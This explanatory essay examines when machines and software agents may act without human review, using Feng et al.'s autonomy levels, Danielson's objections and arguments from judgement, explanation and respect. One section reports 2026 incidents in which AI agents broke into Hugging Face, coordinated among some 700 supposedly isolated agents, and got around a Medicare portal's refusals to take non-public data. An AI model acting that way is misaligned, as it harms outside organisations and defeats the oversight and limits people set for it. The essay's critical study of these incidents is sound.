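# Machines and software that act without human oversight: what they may decide alone

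## What is a semi-autonomous system, and when does it act without human oversight?

A semi-autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out some actions itself, within limits that people have set. The term covers robots, the control systems of factories and power stations, and software agents, which are programs that act on other systems, for example by sending messages, moving money or changing records. Such systems now take many actions that nobody checks first. Whether that is acceptable depends on the action, whom it affects and what people can still do about it afterwards, and even ordinary machines differ greatly on these points.

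A robot vacuum cleaner chooses its route across the floor, steers around chairs and returns to its charger when the battery runs low. The manufacturer decided how it reacts to the top of a staircase. The owner set the hours at which it runs and may have closed off a room. Anyone at home can interrupt it by picking it up.

A program that blocks suspicious card payments checks each payment while the customer waits. It compares the payment with the card's usual pattern, calculates a fraud score and refuses the payment if the score passes a threshold. Bank staff chose the data and the threshold, but none of them sees the payment before the program refuses it. The cardholder can ring the bank to have the block lifted, but this may be too late for the purchase.

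The AI agent in this comparison is a language model connected to tools that let it edit files and send messages. *Trustworthy agents*, a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the process as a loop: the model plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it has finished or needs to check in with someone. Suppose a user asks the agent to tidy a set of project documents and send colleagues a note about the changes. The agent decides which files to open, what to rewrite and how to word the note. The user sets the task and chooses which folders and accounts the agent can use. Depending on the settings, the user may approve each step, interrupt partway through, or find out what the agent did at the end.

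Researchers do not agree on what counts as an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that OpenAI's definition stresses finishing tasks independently, while Anthropic's stresses the model's control over its own process. The choice of definition makes little difference here, because a system that meets either one can change a file or send a message that no person has read.

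### Two meanings of autonomy

Engineers use "autonomy" to mean acting without direct control. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement. In this sense, a system can have different degrees of autonomy over different decisions. The vacuum cleaner has a good deal of autonomy over its route but none over its schedule.

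Philosophers usually use "autonomy" in a more demanding sense, to mean governing oneself by reasons. Hooker and Kim (2019) set out a Kantian version in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*. They count behaviour as autonomous action only if the agent's own reasons could explain it, in addition to any physical explanation. A mosquito's bite does not qualify, because chemistry and biology explain all of it. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent, and Hooker and Kim hold that ethical principles are simply conditions of coherence. For example, someone who lies whenever it is convenient must accept the same policy for everybody, but then nobody would believe the lies. They conclude that a truly autonomous machine could not act unethically. This conclusion depends on a contested theory of ethics, and they do not claim that anyone can or should build such a machine.

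The engineer's sense of autonomy is enough for deciding what to leave to machines, because a traveller whose payment fails is stranded whether or not the program had reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* says that responsibility requires autonomy but autonomy does not require responsibility, so a system can have a lot of technical autonomy without being something anyone could sensibly blame. Hooker and Kim themselves say that ethical principles apply to the designer until machines are autonomous in their sense of the word.

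Verbs like "choose" and "decide" are best read here as shorthand for computation, although they could be taken in the philosopher's sense. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, treats such verbs this way and makes no claim about intention or consciousness.

A machine can have moral effects without any moral understanding. James Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), which counts software among robots, distinguishes four kinds of agent. Ethical impact agents help or harm people, whether or not anyone intended it. A digital watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have safety or security built into their design. For example, a cash machine checks the balance, pays out the right sum and often caps the day's withdrawals. An explicit ethical agent would identify the ethical considerations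 in a situation and work out a reasonable answer when principles conflict. Full ethical agents also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do.

Moor's most useful example is a date-comparing program with the millennium bug. It stores years as two digits, so the same code does good until the end of 1999 and then does harm by treating later dates as earlier ones. The card-blocking program belongs in the same category as the cash machine, because it is designed to protect but doesn't understand what a missed train means. In 2009 Moor thought explicit ethical agents existed only in fiction. Whether today's language models have changed that is open to dispute, but a badly worded message to a colleague does harm either way.

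### Review, oversight and the loop

Human review means that a person examines a particular decision and can change it, before or after it takes effect. Human oversight is broader and includes review along with any other way people can watch, correct or stop a system. A bank clerk who lifts a block on a payment after a phone call reviews one decision. An analyst who notices that refusals have doubled since Monday, and switches off a rule introduced that day, exercises oversight without checking any individual payment. A system can therefore act without review thousands of times a day and still be under oversight. It acts without oversight when nobody can watch, correct or stop it in time to affect the outcome.

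People in the field describe the human role in terms of a loop. A person is in the loop when the system cannot act until that person approves. A person is on the loop when they watch the system act and can intervene. People are out of the loop when nobody can intervene in time. These labels suit single actions better than whole systems. The owner of the vacuum cleaner is on the loop while reading in the next room, but out of it at the office unless they can control the machine remotely. Bank staff are out of the loop during the second the program takes to refuse a payment, though the same bank may require an employee's approval before it closes an account.

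Being unable to step in before a system acts matters less when people can repair the effects afterwards. An action is reversible if people can undo its effects in time and at an acceptable cost. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a governance scheme from ExxonMobil staff, contrasts a coding agent that commits changes to a version-control system, which keeps the earlier version, with an agent that sends control commands to a chemical process, whose earlier state cannot be restored. The blocked payment is harder to classify, because the bank can easily lift the block but the traveller may be unable to undo its effects. A bank that judged reversibility only from its own side would count the case as harmless.

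Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command) made by customers' agents built on Claude. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still many actions when the total is very large. These figures call for some caution because Claude did the classifying, the data come from one supplier, and long coding jobs with many small steps weigh heavily in the sample. Having a human in the loop "in some way" also doesn't necessarily mean that a person approved each action.

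Anthropic's data on Claude Code, its coding agent, show users letting it do more without approval as they gain experience. By default, the agent asks the user to approve each action. Newer users turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic takes this as evidence of active monitoring, which is plausible. However, the most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing technical context or corrections and to deal with an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much, so the interruption rate is weak evidence of whether users would notice a dangerous step.

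The agent can also escalate, which means passing a decision back to a person when a stated condition is met. Claude Code does something similar when it stops to ask a question, which it did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic concedes that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments.

A person on the loop also needs a working way to stop the system. Staufer and colleagues reviewed public documents for 30 agents, without testing the products, and found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. They found none for four others, even though those agents run on their own. Some business platforms only allow stopping every agent at once, which an employee might well hesitate to do when only one is misbehaving.

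### Recommending and acting

A system recommends when a person must act on its output before anything changes, and it acts when the output itself changes something, such as a record, a valve or a bank balance. According to Zheng and colleagues, a faulty recommendation can make a human decision worse, but a faulty action has already happened by the time anyone sees it.

The line between the two has never been sharp. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this line of work back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale of automation, which they drew up for the remote control of undersea equipment. VentureBeat's *We keep talking about AI agents* describes some of the levels. At level 3 the computer narrows the choice to a few options. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object and then goes ahead. At level 9 it informs the person only if it "decides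 to". Even at level 3 the computer makes part of the decision, because the person never considers the options it has removed. At level 6, a person who is away during the time allowed for objections has in effect consented.

A recommendation that people always follow works as a decision. Suppose the bank stops blocking payments automatically and has a clerk confirm each proposed block. If the clerk confirms them all, the same payments are blocked as before, but with a delay and the clerk's name on file. Feng and colleagues likewise argue that an agent that can earn money poses similar risks whether it acts alone or needs only a simple approval from its user.

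However, a reviewer who constantly agrees may still be useful. A clerk working with a very accurate program might rightly approve a thousand proposals in a row and refuse the next. The clerk is a real check if they have the information, time and authority to refuse, and are willing to use them. How often reviewers meet that standard is an empirical question that needs separate treatment.

### Five roles for the user

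Feng and colleagues grade autonomy by how much is left for the user to do. They imagine one request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, handled at each of five levels. The model, its tools and its computer stay the same throughout, to show that the level of autonomy is a design choice.

| Level and user's role | How the work on the report goes | What the user can do |
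|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and researches; the agent suggests search terms, summarises and completes code when asked | Direct everything; the agent takes no step without a request or approval |
| 2. Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks | Change the agent's work or take it over at any point |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user about preferences and sources | Comment, pause and request changes, perhaps without being able to take over |
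| 4. Approver | The agent chooses sources, data and format, and asks only for a password or a yes or no | Approve or reject, and specify beforehand which actions need approval |
| 5. Observer | The agent produces the whole report without asking | Read the activity log and use an emergency off switch |

The user has much less say as an approver (level 4) than as a consultant (level 3), a difference that is easy to underrate because the agent checks with the user in both cases. When preparing a report, a level 3 agent asks what the user wants from it, while a level 4 agent chooses a casual document in bullet points and then asks for confirmation.

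The vacuum cleaner's owner is mostly an observer, or an approver if the machine stops and calls for help when it gets stuck under the sofa. The AI agent's level depends on how it is used. It is near level 1 if the user plans the work and approves every edit, and at level 4 if it rewrites the files freely and asks only before sending the note. Among real products, Staufer and colleagues put chat assistants at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents, which click through websites on a user's behalf, at levels 4 to 5. Businesses also set up agents that start on a trigger, such as an incoming email. These often run at levels 3 to 5 with nobody involved during the task, even though an employee configured them step by step beforehand.

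The card-blocking program shows a limit of the scale. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever requests the agent's services. Here that is the bank, which is also the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. The bank is an observer when the program refuses payments automatically and an approver when it sends doubtful payments to an analyst. The scale has no level for the cardholder, who is an affected person, someone whose situation the system changes whether or not they use it or agreed to it. Affected people may have no control over a system even when its user has full control. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of what workers want from workplace AI, observes that research on agent autonomy and oversight has centred on the agent's immediate user.

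### Ability and permission

A system's permitted autonomy is what it is allowed to do alone, which is separate from what it is able to do. Zheng and colleagues compare this to an employee who is capable of a task but must still get approval before doing it. Their scheme rates ability and permission on separate five-step scales. Permission can be set anywhere up to the level of ability, depending on risk, reversibility and who will answer for the result, so a test of ability alone cannot determine it. They rated a company's data-engineering agent high for ability and deliberately held it to a lower level of permission.

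A system can also be highly autonomous without being very capable. Feng and colleagues imagine a program that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background with no supervision. Another agent, with many powerful tools, may pause for its user's advice before going further. A better model does not make a system more autonomous unless someone allows it to.

Anthropic thinks that existing models can handle more autonomy than they are permitted to exercise in practice. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases, whereas better models alone would have produced jumps, so Anthropic suspects that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all played a part. The company sells these models, and it admits that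 the length of a stretch of work is an imperfect measure of autonomy. Even if its conclusion is right, the ability to handle more autonomy is not by itself a reason to permit it.

In Moor's example, a robot might be entirely competent to decide what someone should have for her next meal, but she would probably still prefer, with good reason, to decide for herself.

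## Why does software without a body raise the same questions as a robot?

A program that refuses a card payment can leave a traveller stranded, even though it has no body. Wendell Wallach, a lecturer and consultant at Yale University, and Colin Allen, a philosopher of science and mind, therefore treated physical robots and software agents together in *Moral machines* (2009), and coined the term "(ro)bots" to cover both. They argued that both can harm people while nobody is directing them, and that most have no way of taking the harm into account.

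### The case for "(ro)bots"

In *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, an interview about the book, Allen says that utilitarians, Kantians, Christians and Buddhists can all agree that anyone we harm has at least a provisional claim against us. Machines already choose between options that help or harm people, without direct human oversight. Allen's examples are programs that approve card payments, systems that allocate resources in hospitals, and automatic sentries on national borders. This argument applies to the card program as much as to the sentry, because it doesn't depend on the machine having a body.

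Wallach and Allen call the software in such systems "ethically blind", meaning that it does no explicit moral reasoning. The card-blocking program has no information about how a wrong refusal would affect the customer, so it treats a traveller buying the last ticket of the night like a shopper with a second card in her purse. Similarly, the robot vacuum cleaner may detect a small object on the floor but can't tell a bottle top from a hearing aid.

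This blindness does little damage when designers can foresee every situation and fix an acceptable response in advance. Allen calls this operational morality, and Moor's cash machine is a good example. The difficulty begins with unforeseen inputs, and Wallach (2010) argues that some systems are already so complex that their programmers cannot predict how they will handle new ones. A robot in a crowded street can meet such inputs, and so can a program reading other people's web pages. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009), Wallach thought that harm to a number of people was most likely to come from computers that control lethal weapons or from those that control power grids or financial networks, which most people would not call robots.

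Allen doesn't want people to take all this work back. In a newspaper essay quoted in *Colin Allen on Moral Machines in the NYTimes* (2012), he wrote that banks and retailers depend on software for everything from card purchases to stock control, and that it frees people to do things machines cannot yet do. He and Wallach conclude that engineers should build some capacity for moral decisions into (ro)bots. Someone can agree that robots and software belong together because of how they affect people, but still prefer to control them with barriers, approvals and off switches rather than give them that capacity.

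### Danielson's objection

The philosopher Peter Danielson admired much of this framework but thought the joint category distorted the subject. Wallach and Allen had argued that the world needs moral machines by citing the American blackout of 2003, in which control software shut down power plants and left people almost no time to intervene. A power network is very different from a service robot, and Danielson thought they had widened the meaning of "robot" to include both.

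Danielson's main complaint was that the wider term also covers programs that roam the web collecting personal information. A power plant's controls may have to act before an engineer could respond. A company that gathers personal records is under no such time pressure, so an employee could check what the program had collected before anyone used it, though this would take some time and money. But when both systems go by one name, the company can claim, as the power plant's operators might, that no human could keep up. Danielson held that companies using data-mining software have no such excuse for avoiding human oversight, even if oversight is expensive. He had looked into the industry and said it routinely treated a call to a toll-free number as consent to use the resulting personal information. He would not have believed any assurance from the industry that built-in moral competence was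 protecting his privacy.

Scale was another concern. A robot usually does its harm in one place, where observers can judge fairly clearly who is responsible. Responsibility is much harder to judge when the system is large and distributed.

Danielson also thought that software is often easier to restrain. A program works in a simpler environment than the physical world, which is why engineers like to test robot designs in simulation. They can tag a data record as private and log every program that opens it, but nobody can do the same for all the objects in a house. His example of a simple restraint is the Robot Exclusion Protocol, a text file in which a website's owner lists the pages that automated programs should not visit. Physical machines need other measures, such as keeping them apart from people. A lift is in effect a robot train, but it travels in an enclosed shaft, so it needs no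 rule for choosing whom to hit.

Danielson is right about urgency. A bank has to answer a payment request at once, but it could take a day to close an account. A bank that closes accounts automatically does so to save on staff, not to meet a deadline. However, urgency doesn't separate robots from software. The vacuum cleaner can nearly always stop and wait, while Danielson's urgent case, the power network, runs on control software and is not a robot in the ordinary sense. Anyone who claims there is no time for human oversight should have to show this for the particular action, whatever kind of machine carries it out.

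The objection also doesn't make the harm any smaller. Someone whose records a company collects and sells has lost privacy, even though the company had plenty of time to check, and if anything that time makes the company more to blame.

Engineers may be able to build in more restraint than a company wants. Danielson gives the example of data recorders. Aircraft carry them, and so did a growing number of trucks when Danielson was writing, but few private cars did. A trucking firm may want evidence of how its drivers behave, whereas private owners have little interest in a device that could provide evidence against them. Companies face a similar choice about whether to keep logs of what their software does. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, warns that poorly governed AI systems can create new routes for attack through excessive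 access or automated actions without adequate safeguards. Software has only the restraints that people build into it. The exclusion protocol is a request, and a programmer who ignores it can still collect the listed pages.

Danielson therefore shows that robots and software need different remedies, but not that software is harmless.

### A blocked doorway and a locked account

Suppose a delivery robot loses track of its position and stops in the entrance to a block of flats. Suppose also that an email security program mistakes a customer's new phone for an intruder's and locks her out. Both do what their designers considered cautious, and both keep someone out of a building or an account she has every right to use.

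| | Robot in the doorway | Program that locks the account |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Rolls up at walking pace | Locks the account in a fraction of a second |
| Number of copies | Each robot can block one doorway | One faulty rule can lock every account that fits it |
| Distance from the victim | A few steps | Possibly another continent |
| Visibility | Anyone passing can see it | The customer finds out when she tries to log in |
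| Kind of injury | Delay, a bruise or, at worst, a blocked fire exit | Lost messages, work or money, and perhaps a record of suspicious activity |
| Ease of stopping | A resident may be able to push it aside | Only the provider can reopen the account |
| Ease of testing | Slow trials with real doors and people | Quick reruns of past logins |

The robot's computer may be as fast as the email provider's, but its motors limit how quickly it can act. A person monitoring the robot therefore has a chance to stop it before it reaches the door. Nobody can step in before the email account locks, so the provider has to set limits beforehand and fix mistakes afterwards.

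Software can be copied many times, even when it runs inside a robot. In the discussion that followed Allen's *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011), the philosopher Jonathan Dancy suggested that trained machines might transfer a whole practical skill from one to another, which people can't do because each of us apparently has to learn it ourselves. A mistake could spread in the same way and cause correlated error, which means the same mistake in many cases or places at once because they share a system. A bad update could stop a whole fleet of delivery robots, but the company had to buy each robot and send it to a different door, whereas an email provider can apply a bad rule to every account it holds at almost no extra cost.

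Neighbours will see the robot, complain, and perhaps drag it out of the way, so a machine among people gets some oversight that nobody planned. Companies can lose this oversight, however. Danielson mentions refuse trucks in Los Angeles whose robotic arms replaced the second crew member, who might have overseen their use. The locked account has no bystanders. The customer may think she has mistyped her password, and ten thousand other customers may each think the same. Only the provider can see that lockouts have jumped since the morning, provided somebody is counting them.

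The people who run software can stop it more easily than the people it affects. An engineer at the email provider may be able to reopen every wrongly locked account with one command, while the robot's owner has to send someone to the door. The resident can probably squeeze past the robot, but the customer has to fill in a form and wait, and she won't see the provider's reply if it goes to the locked account.

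Software is easier to test than a robot. The provider can run last year's logins through a new rule overnight and count the honest customers it would have locked out. Robot trials take longer, and success in simulation doesn't guarantee success in a real corridor. But the provider's count depends on accurate records, and a customer who gave up and opened an account elsewhere may be recorded as an intruder whom the program kept out.

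Robots usually pose a greater risk of physical injury than software does. A heavy robot can crush a foot, and one that blocks the only exit during a fire can cause deaths. A locked account could also endanger someone, for example if it held instructions for urgent medical treatment, but this is unusual. Understandably, people who wrote rules for machines began with physical injury.

### Why rules about bodily harm miss the locked account

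The best-known rules of this kind are the three laws Isaac Asimov wrote for the robots in his stories. A robot must not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey people unless that would break the first law, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the others. If "harm" means bodily harm, the email program complies with these laws, because it has physically injured nobody and has obeyed the company that runs it.

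Reading "harm" more broadly doesn't help much. Locking the account harms the customer if the new phone is hers. Leaving it open may harm her if the phone belongs to a thief, and the first law also forbids harm through inaction. The program would have to weigh the two risks, but the law gives no way to do so. The second law is also hard to apply, because the customer wants the account open and the provider has ordered the program to lock it. Wallach points out more generally that Asimov's stories show what goes wrong when a robot receives conflicting orders from different people.

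In 1985 Asimov added a law that put humanity as a whole above the other three. *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges* says that this did nothing to remove the dilemmas. It also cites Roger Clarke, who suggested that an engineer might conclude from the stories that rules are a poor way to design robots that must behave morally. The locked account doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because a narrow rule, such as never locking an account without offering another way to prove one's identity, would help this customer a good deal. Asimov's laws fail her because they are so general and focus on physical danger.

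Machine-guarding standards call for fences, covers and switches that cut the power when someone opens a gate. The general American rule on machine guarding protects the operator and other employees in the machine's area from hazards such as rotating parts and flying chips, so it identifies the people at risk by where they stand. The email customer may be thousands of miles from the provider's computers. It would also make no sense to protect her by keeping her away from the system, because she uses the account to get at her messages.

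Bodily harm is also easier to measure in advance. An engineer can test how hard a robot's arm presses on a shoulder and set a limit that suits most people. The harm from two weeks without email varies far more, and might be a nuisance for one person and a lost contract for another. A limit on the harm to any one person would also miss a fault that wastes an hour for each of a million people.

Lost money, lost access and lost standing each need a different repair. A bank can refund money, though the refund may come too late to prevent a missed rent payment. Reopening an account next week may also be too late to help, like unblocking a traveller's card after the train has left. Standing is even harder to restore. If the email provider marks the customer as a suspected fraudster and shares this with other companies, they may go on refusing her after her account is open again, and she may never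 learn why. A safety inspector looking for damage would miss all these harms because everything had worked normally.

Security agencies take losses other than injury seriously. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), issued with its partner agencies in other countries, says AI is increasing the risk of operational disruption, financial loss, exposed data and regulatory penalties. But it addresses leaders of organisations, and most of these losses would be the organisation's own. A customer whom a company wrongly locks out could lose a great deal without the company losing anything.

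### AI agents in other organisations' systems

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had entered outside organisations' systems without authorisation. In the first case to become public, agents in an OpenAI cyber security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* the same month. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 of them had joined the attack, whereas a group of robots that large would be hard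 to assemble by accident.

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It also began an extensive review of what its models had been doing elsewhere, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. One model's code had run on 15 systems, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Anthropic later said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

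The case with the fullest public record happened earlier but took longer to become public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one government institute. It then entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

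OpenAI's staff had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, but the company did not notify the government until 10 September, 84 days after the breach according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. It sent the notification by email to a public inbox for security tips. Staff at the agency responsible for Medicare opened the email about a day and a half later, and it took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. The government told the public on 24 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems had missed the intrusion.

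The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", which seems fair on the evidence about the data. The agent's behaviour is more worrying than the damage, because it found a way around the portal's refusals. In his interview, long before this incident, Allen had said that a robot following an instruction must not use whatever means it likes and disregard people it isn't working for. A software agent can do the same things without a body.

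These cases give Danielson partial support on logging. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told an Australian parliamentary hearing that his company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face intrusion and found no similar cases on Australian sites. Few factories could search their past records so thoroughly. But OpenAI's records did not prevent the Medicare breach, and no one at the company found it in them for almost two months.

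The cases also suggest that software is no safer to test than a robot. All three happened while a company was training or evaluating its models. A robot that goes wrong in a closed test hall will usually stay there, but an agent on a test computer with internet access can reach other people's systems. A mistake in setting up the test can therefore harm people who have nothing to do with it.

In October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to the Australian parliamentary inquiry and said the company now monitored its models in real time during tests. He said this had enabled OpenAI to tell the state of New South Wales about another unauthorised access within 48 hours, Infobae reports. The inquiry then recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent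 safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review creates no new duty, although some news reports said that AI companies would now have to report incidents immediately. The recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) is only that the government "consider" compulsory reporting within a time limit. The government plans legislation for 2027. It is also considering an offence of failing to prevent harm, which UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* says could apply to developers who did not take reasonable measures to stop a model acting harmfully.

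HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the Medicare access broke no existing law. Nobody has tested this in court, and the federal police had not opened an investigation because they had received no formal report of a crime. For now, companies decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

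## What are the moral reasons for and against having a person review each decision?

When a decision isn't urgent, a person could check it before it takes effect. The main moral arguments for this concern judgement, explanation and respect, and one example can test all three. Suppose a university uses software that removes students from their courses when their attendance falls below 60%. The software removes a student who missed five weeks while her father was dying, and no member of staff looks at her case first.

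### Judgement

Premise 1: The right decision about a person often depends on details that no rule lists in advance.

Premise 2: A machine can only apply rules that somebody listed in advance.

Premise 3: A person can recognise the details that matter when they come up.

Conclusion: A person should review each decision of this kind.

Jonathan Dancy defended the first premise in his 2011 exchange with Allen. He wrote that a slight difference between two situations can change what someone should do, and that no principles seem to determine how. His example was negligence, which has no general criteria. People who understand the concept can still tell case by case whether someone was negligent, which is why the Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, leaves the matter to the jury. If the university added an exception for bereavement, it would still have to decide whether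 the exception covered a student who lost the grandmother who raised her, or one whose father died two years ago and who has only now stopped coping.

Allen agreed with most of this. He treated ethical principles as rules of thumb that point to features that might matter in a given case, and he thought no higher principle could settle conflicts between them. They differed over what engineers should try to build. Dancy said that nobody had any idea how to build a machine that follows moral principles, and that people should not try. Allen took him to be dismissing machines with subtle judgement as well, and replied that before giving up on something more limited, he would need to see a much more detailed case about the risks. Dancy answered that he had meant only machines that follow principles.

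Dancy had already conceded that the second premise might be false. He suggested that connectionist machines, which adjust the links between their parts during training, might learn from previous cases much as children do under guidance. He asked only that a machine select the appropriate option in each situation, not that it also regret the good it had to leave undone, as a wise person does. Someone can therefore believe that no set of rules covers every case and still allow that a machine might decide well.

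Today's language models learn from examples too, though this doesn't show that they have learned the right lessons. In *First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher John Tasioulas describes a further doubt, that sound moral reasoning may require emotions. Fear, for example, helps people register that a threat is urgent. He thinks a machine is more likely to reason well about morality if morality is a matter of calculating consequences than if it calls for judgement informed by many emotions. On Dancy's view, however, a lack of fear counts against a machine only if it leads to bad choices, and people can look for bad choices by comparing the machine's choices with those of people they trust.

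The third premise also needs some care, because a clerk who sees only the attendance figure has no more information than the program. To use his judgement, he would have to ask the student what had happened. The university can't avoid this work by having the program pass unusual cases to staff, because nothing in the attendance record marks her case as unusual. The argument from judgement therefore supports giving her a hearing more than it supports having a person review the same record.

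### Explanation

Premise 1: People need to know the reasons for a decision about them, so that they can contest it or change what they do.

Premise 2: An institution with power over people owes them what they need for this.

Premise 3: Only a person who has reviewed the decision can give those reasons.

Conclusion: A person should review each decision.

Kate Vredenburgh defends a right of this kind in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She bases it on people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, roughly the ability to represent their interests to decision-makers and pursue them within an institution. If the university tells the student that her attendance was 58% and the threshold is 60%, she can point out that the register left out her laboratory sessions or, if the figure is right, attend more often. If the university says only that a model rated her likely to drop out, she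 can't easily do either.

The example also shows that the third premise is false. The attendance program's reason for removing the student can be stated exactly, whereas a tutor who removed her on a hunch might struggle to explain why. Some automated decisions are much harder to explain. Tasioulas points out that companies often keep their algorithms and training data secret for commercial reasons, and that even the people operating a machine that learns from data may not know what rule it is following. Lawmakers could deal with the secrecy, but human review doesn't solve the second problem, because a clerk who approves a score he can't interpret can't explain it to the student. A language model could write a fluent reason for every removal, but a reason given by a model or a person helps the student only if it is the one that actually determined the decision.

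Tasioulas has a stronger point about accountability. He argues that a fully automated process has no decision-maker whom one can ask for reasons and hold to account for them. The student may understand that she fell below 60% and still want somebody to defend the rule. The head of the university can do that without having reviewed her case, provided the head adopted the rule and has the power to change it. Explanation therefore requires understandable systems, and people who will defend them and hear appeals. It requires a person to review each decision only where the reasons are too complicated for the system to state.

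### Respect

Premise 1: Some decisions matter so much to a person that whoever makes them should be able to understand what is at stake for that person.

Premise 2: Machines can't grasp this.

Conclusion: A person should make these decisions, however accurate the machine is.

Tasioulas asks readers to imagine people who have been out of work for months and whose applications no human being has read. He finds something cold and potentially disrespectful in this process, even if the software is as good as the average recruiter. He quotes a plumber who called it "a bit dehumanising". Some services delay their automatic rejections, presumably so that applicants will think a person read their applications, which suggests the companies believe applicants care about this.

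Tasioulas argues that decisions about life and liberty lose something of value unless the agent making them can take responsibility for them. For us, he says, that agent is a human being who can understand and empathise with another human being's situation. He draws on the philosopher David Wiggins, who held that people can understand one another because they share a human nature, which also gives them a reason not to treat each other as tools.

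Tasioulas's most interesting example is mercy. The law usually leaves a judge a range of sentences, more than one of which may be reasonable. A judge who believes that an offender has repented can choose a lighter sentence as a kind of gift. A program could also choose the lighter sentence, but in his view it has no character or values of its own to express in doing so. The same freedom also lets judges favour people who remind them of their own children, so an offender who got the heavier sentence might reasonably prefer a system that leaves no room for mercy.

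Having a person decide matters more for some decisions than for others, and for some it doesn't matter at all. Tasioulas suggests that in cancer diagnosis perhaps only accuracy matters. Human involvement can also be unwelcome. He mentions an elderly person who needs help with bathing and may find a robot less embarrassing than a carer.

Another complaint about respect is that a program may fail to treat someone as an individual if it predicts what she will do from the behaviour of people like her. The attendance program avoids this fault because it uses only her own record. A program that used her postcode would have it, and so would an admissions tutor who relied on the same statistics. Better design can remove this problem, but the decision would still not be made by a fellow human being.

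The argument from respect also requires more than review. If the clerk confirms a hundred removals in a morning, a person has technically decided about the student, but nobody has grasped what losing her place would mean to her. An institution that takes this argument seriously has to give its staff enough time to think about each person, which makes it the most expensive of the three arguments to satisfy.

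### When review does harm

Suppose the program proposes 2,000 removals a year and a proper hearing takes three hours of staff time. The hearings would take 6,000 hours, which is most of a working year for four employees. Those employees could otherwise look for students who have stopped turning up, while there is still a chance of helping them. Waiting for a hearing can also harm students. A student who has already lost her place and waits six weeks may miss her exams, but the wait does her little harm if she can keep attending in the meantime.

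People are also inconsistent and prejudiced. Tasioulas notes that judges have been more lenient or harsher depending on the time of day and, more worryingly, on the offender's class, ethnicity or race. A fixed program gives the same answer to the same record at any time of day, but it can also apply a prejudice consistently. COMPAS, a program that some American courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending, was twice as likely to mistakenly label black offenders high risk as white offenders, and twice as likely to mistakenly label white offenders low risk as black offenders. Such programs learn from records of what people did, so they can pick up the faults their designers hoped to avoid. Comparing a machine with a person therefore requires looking at whom their errors harm as well as how many each makes.

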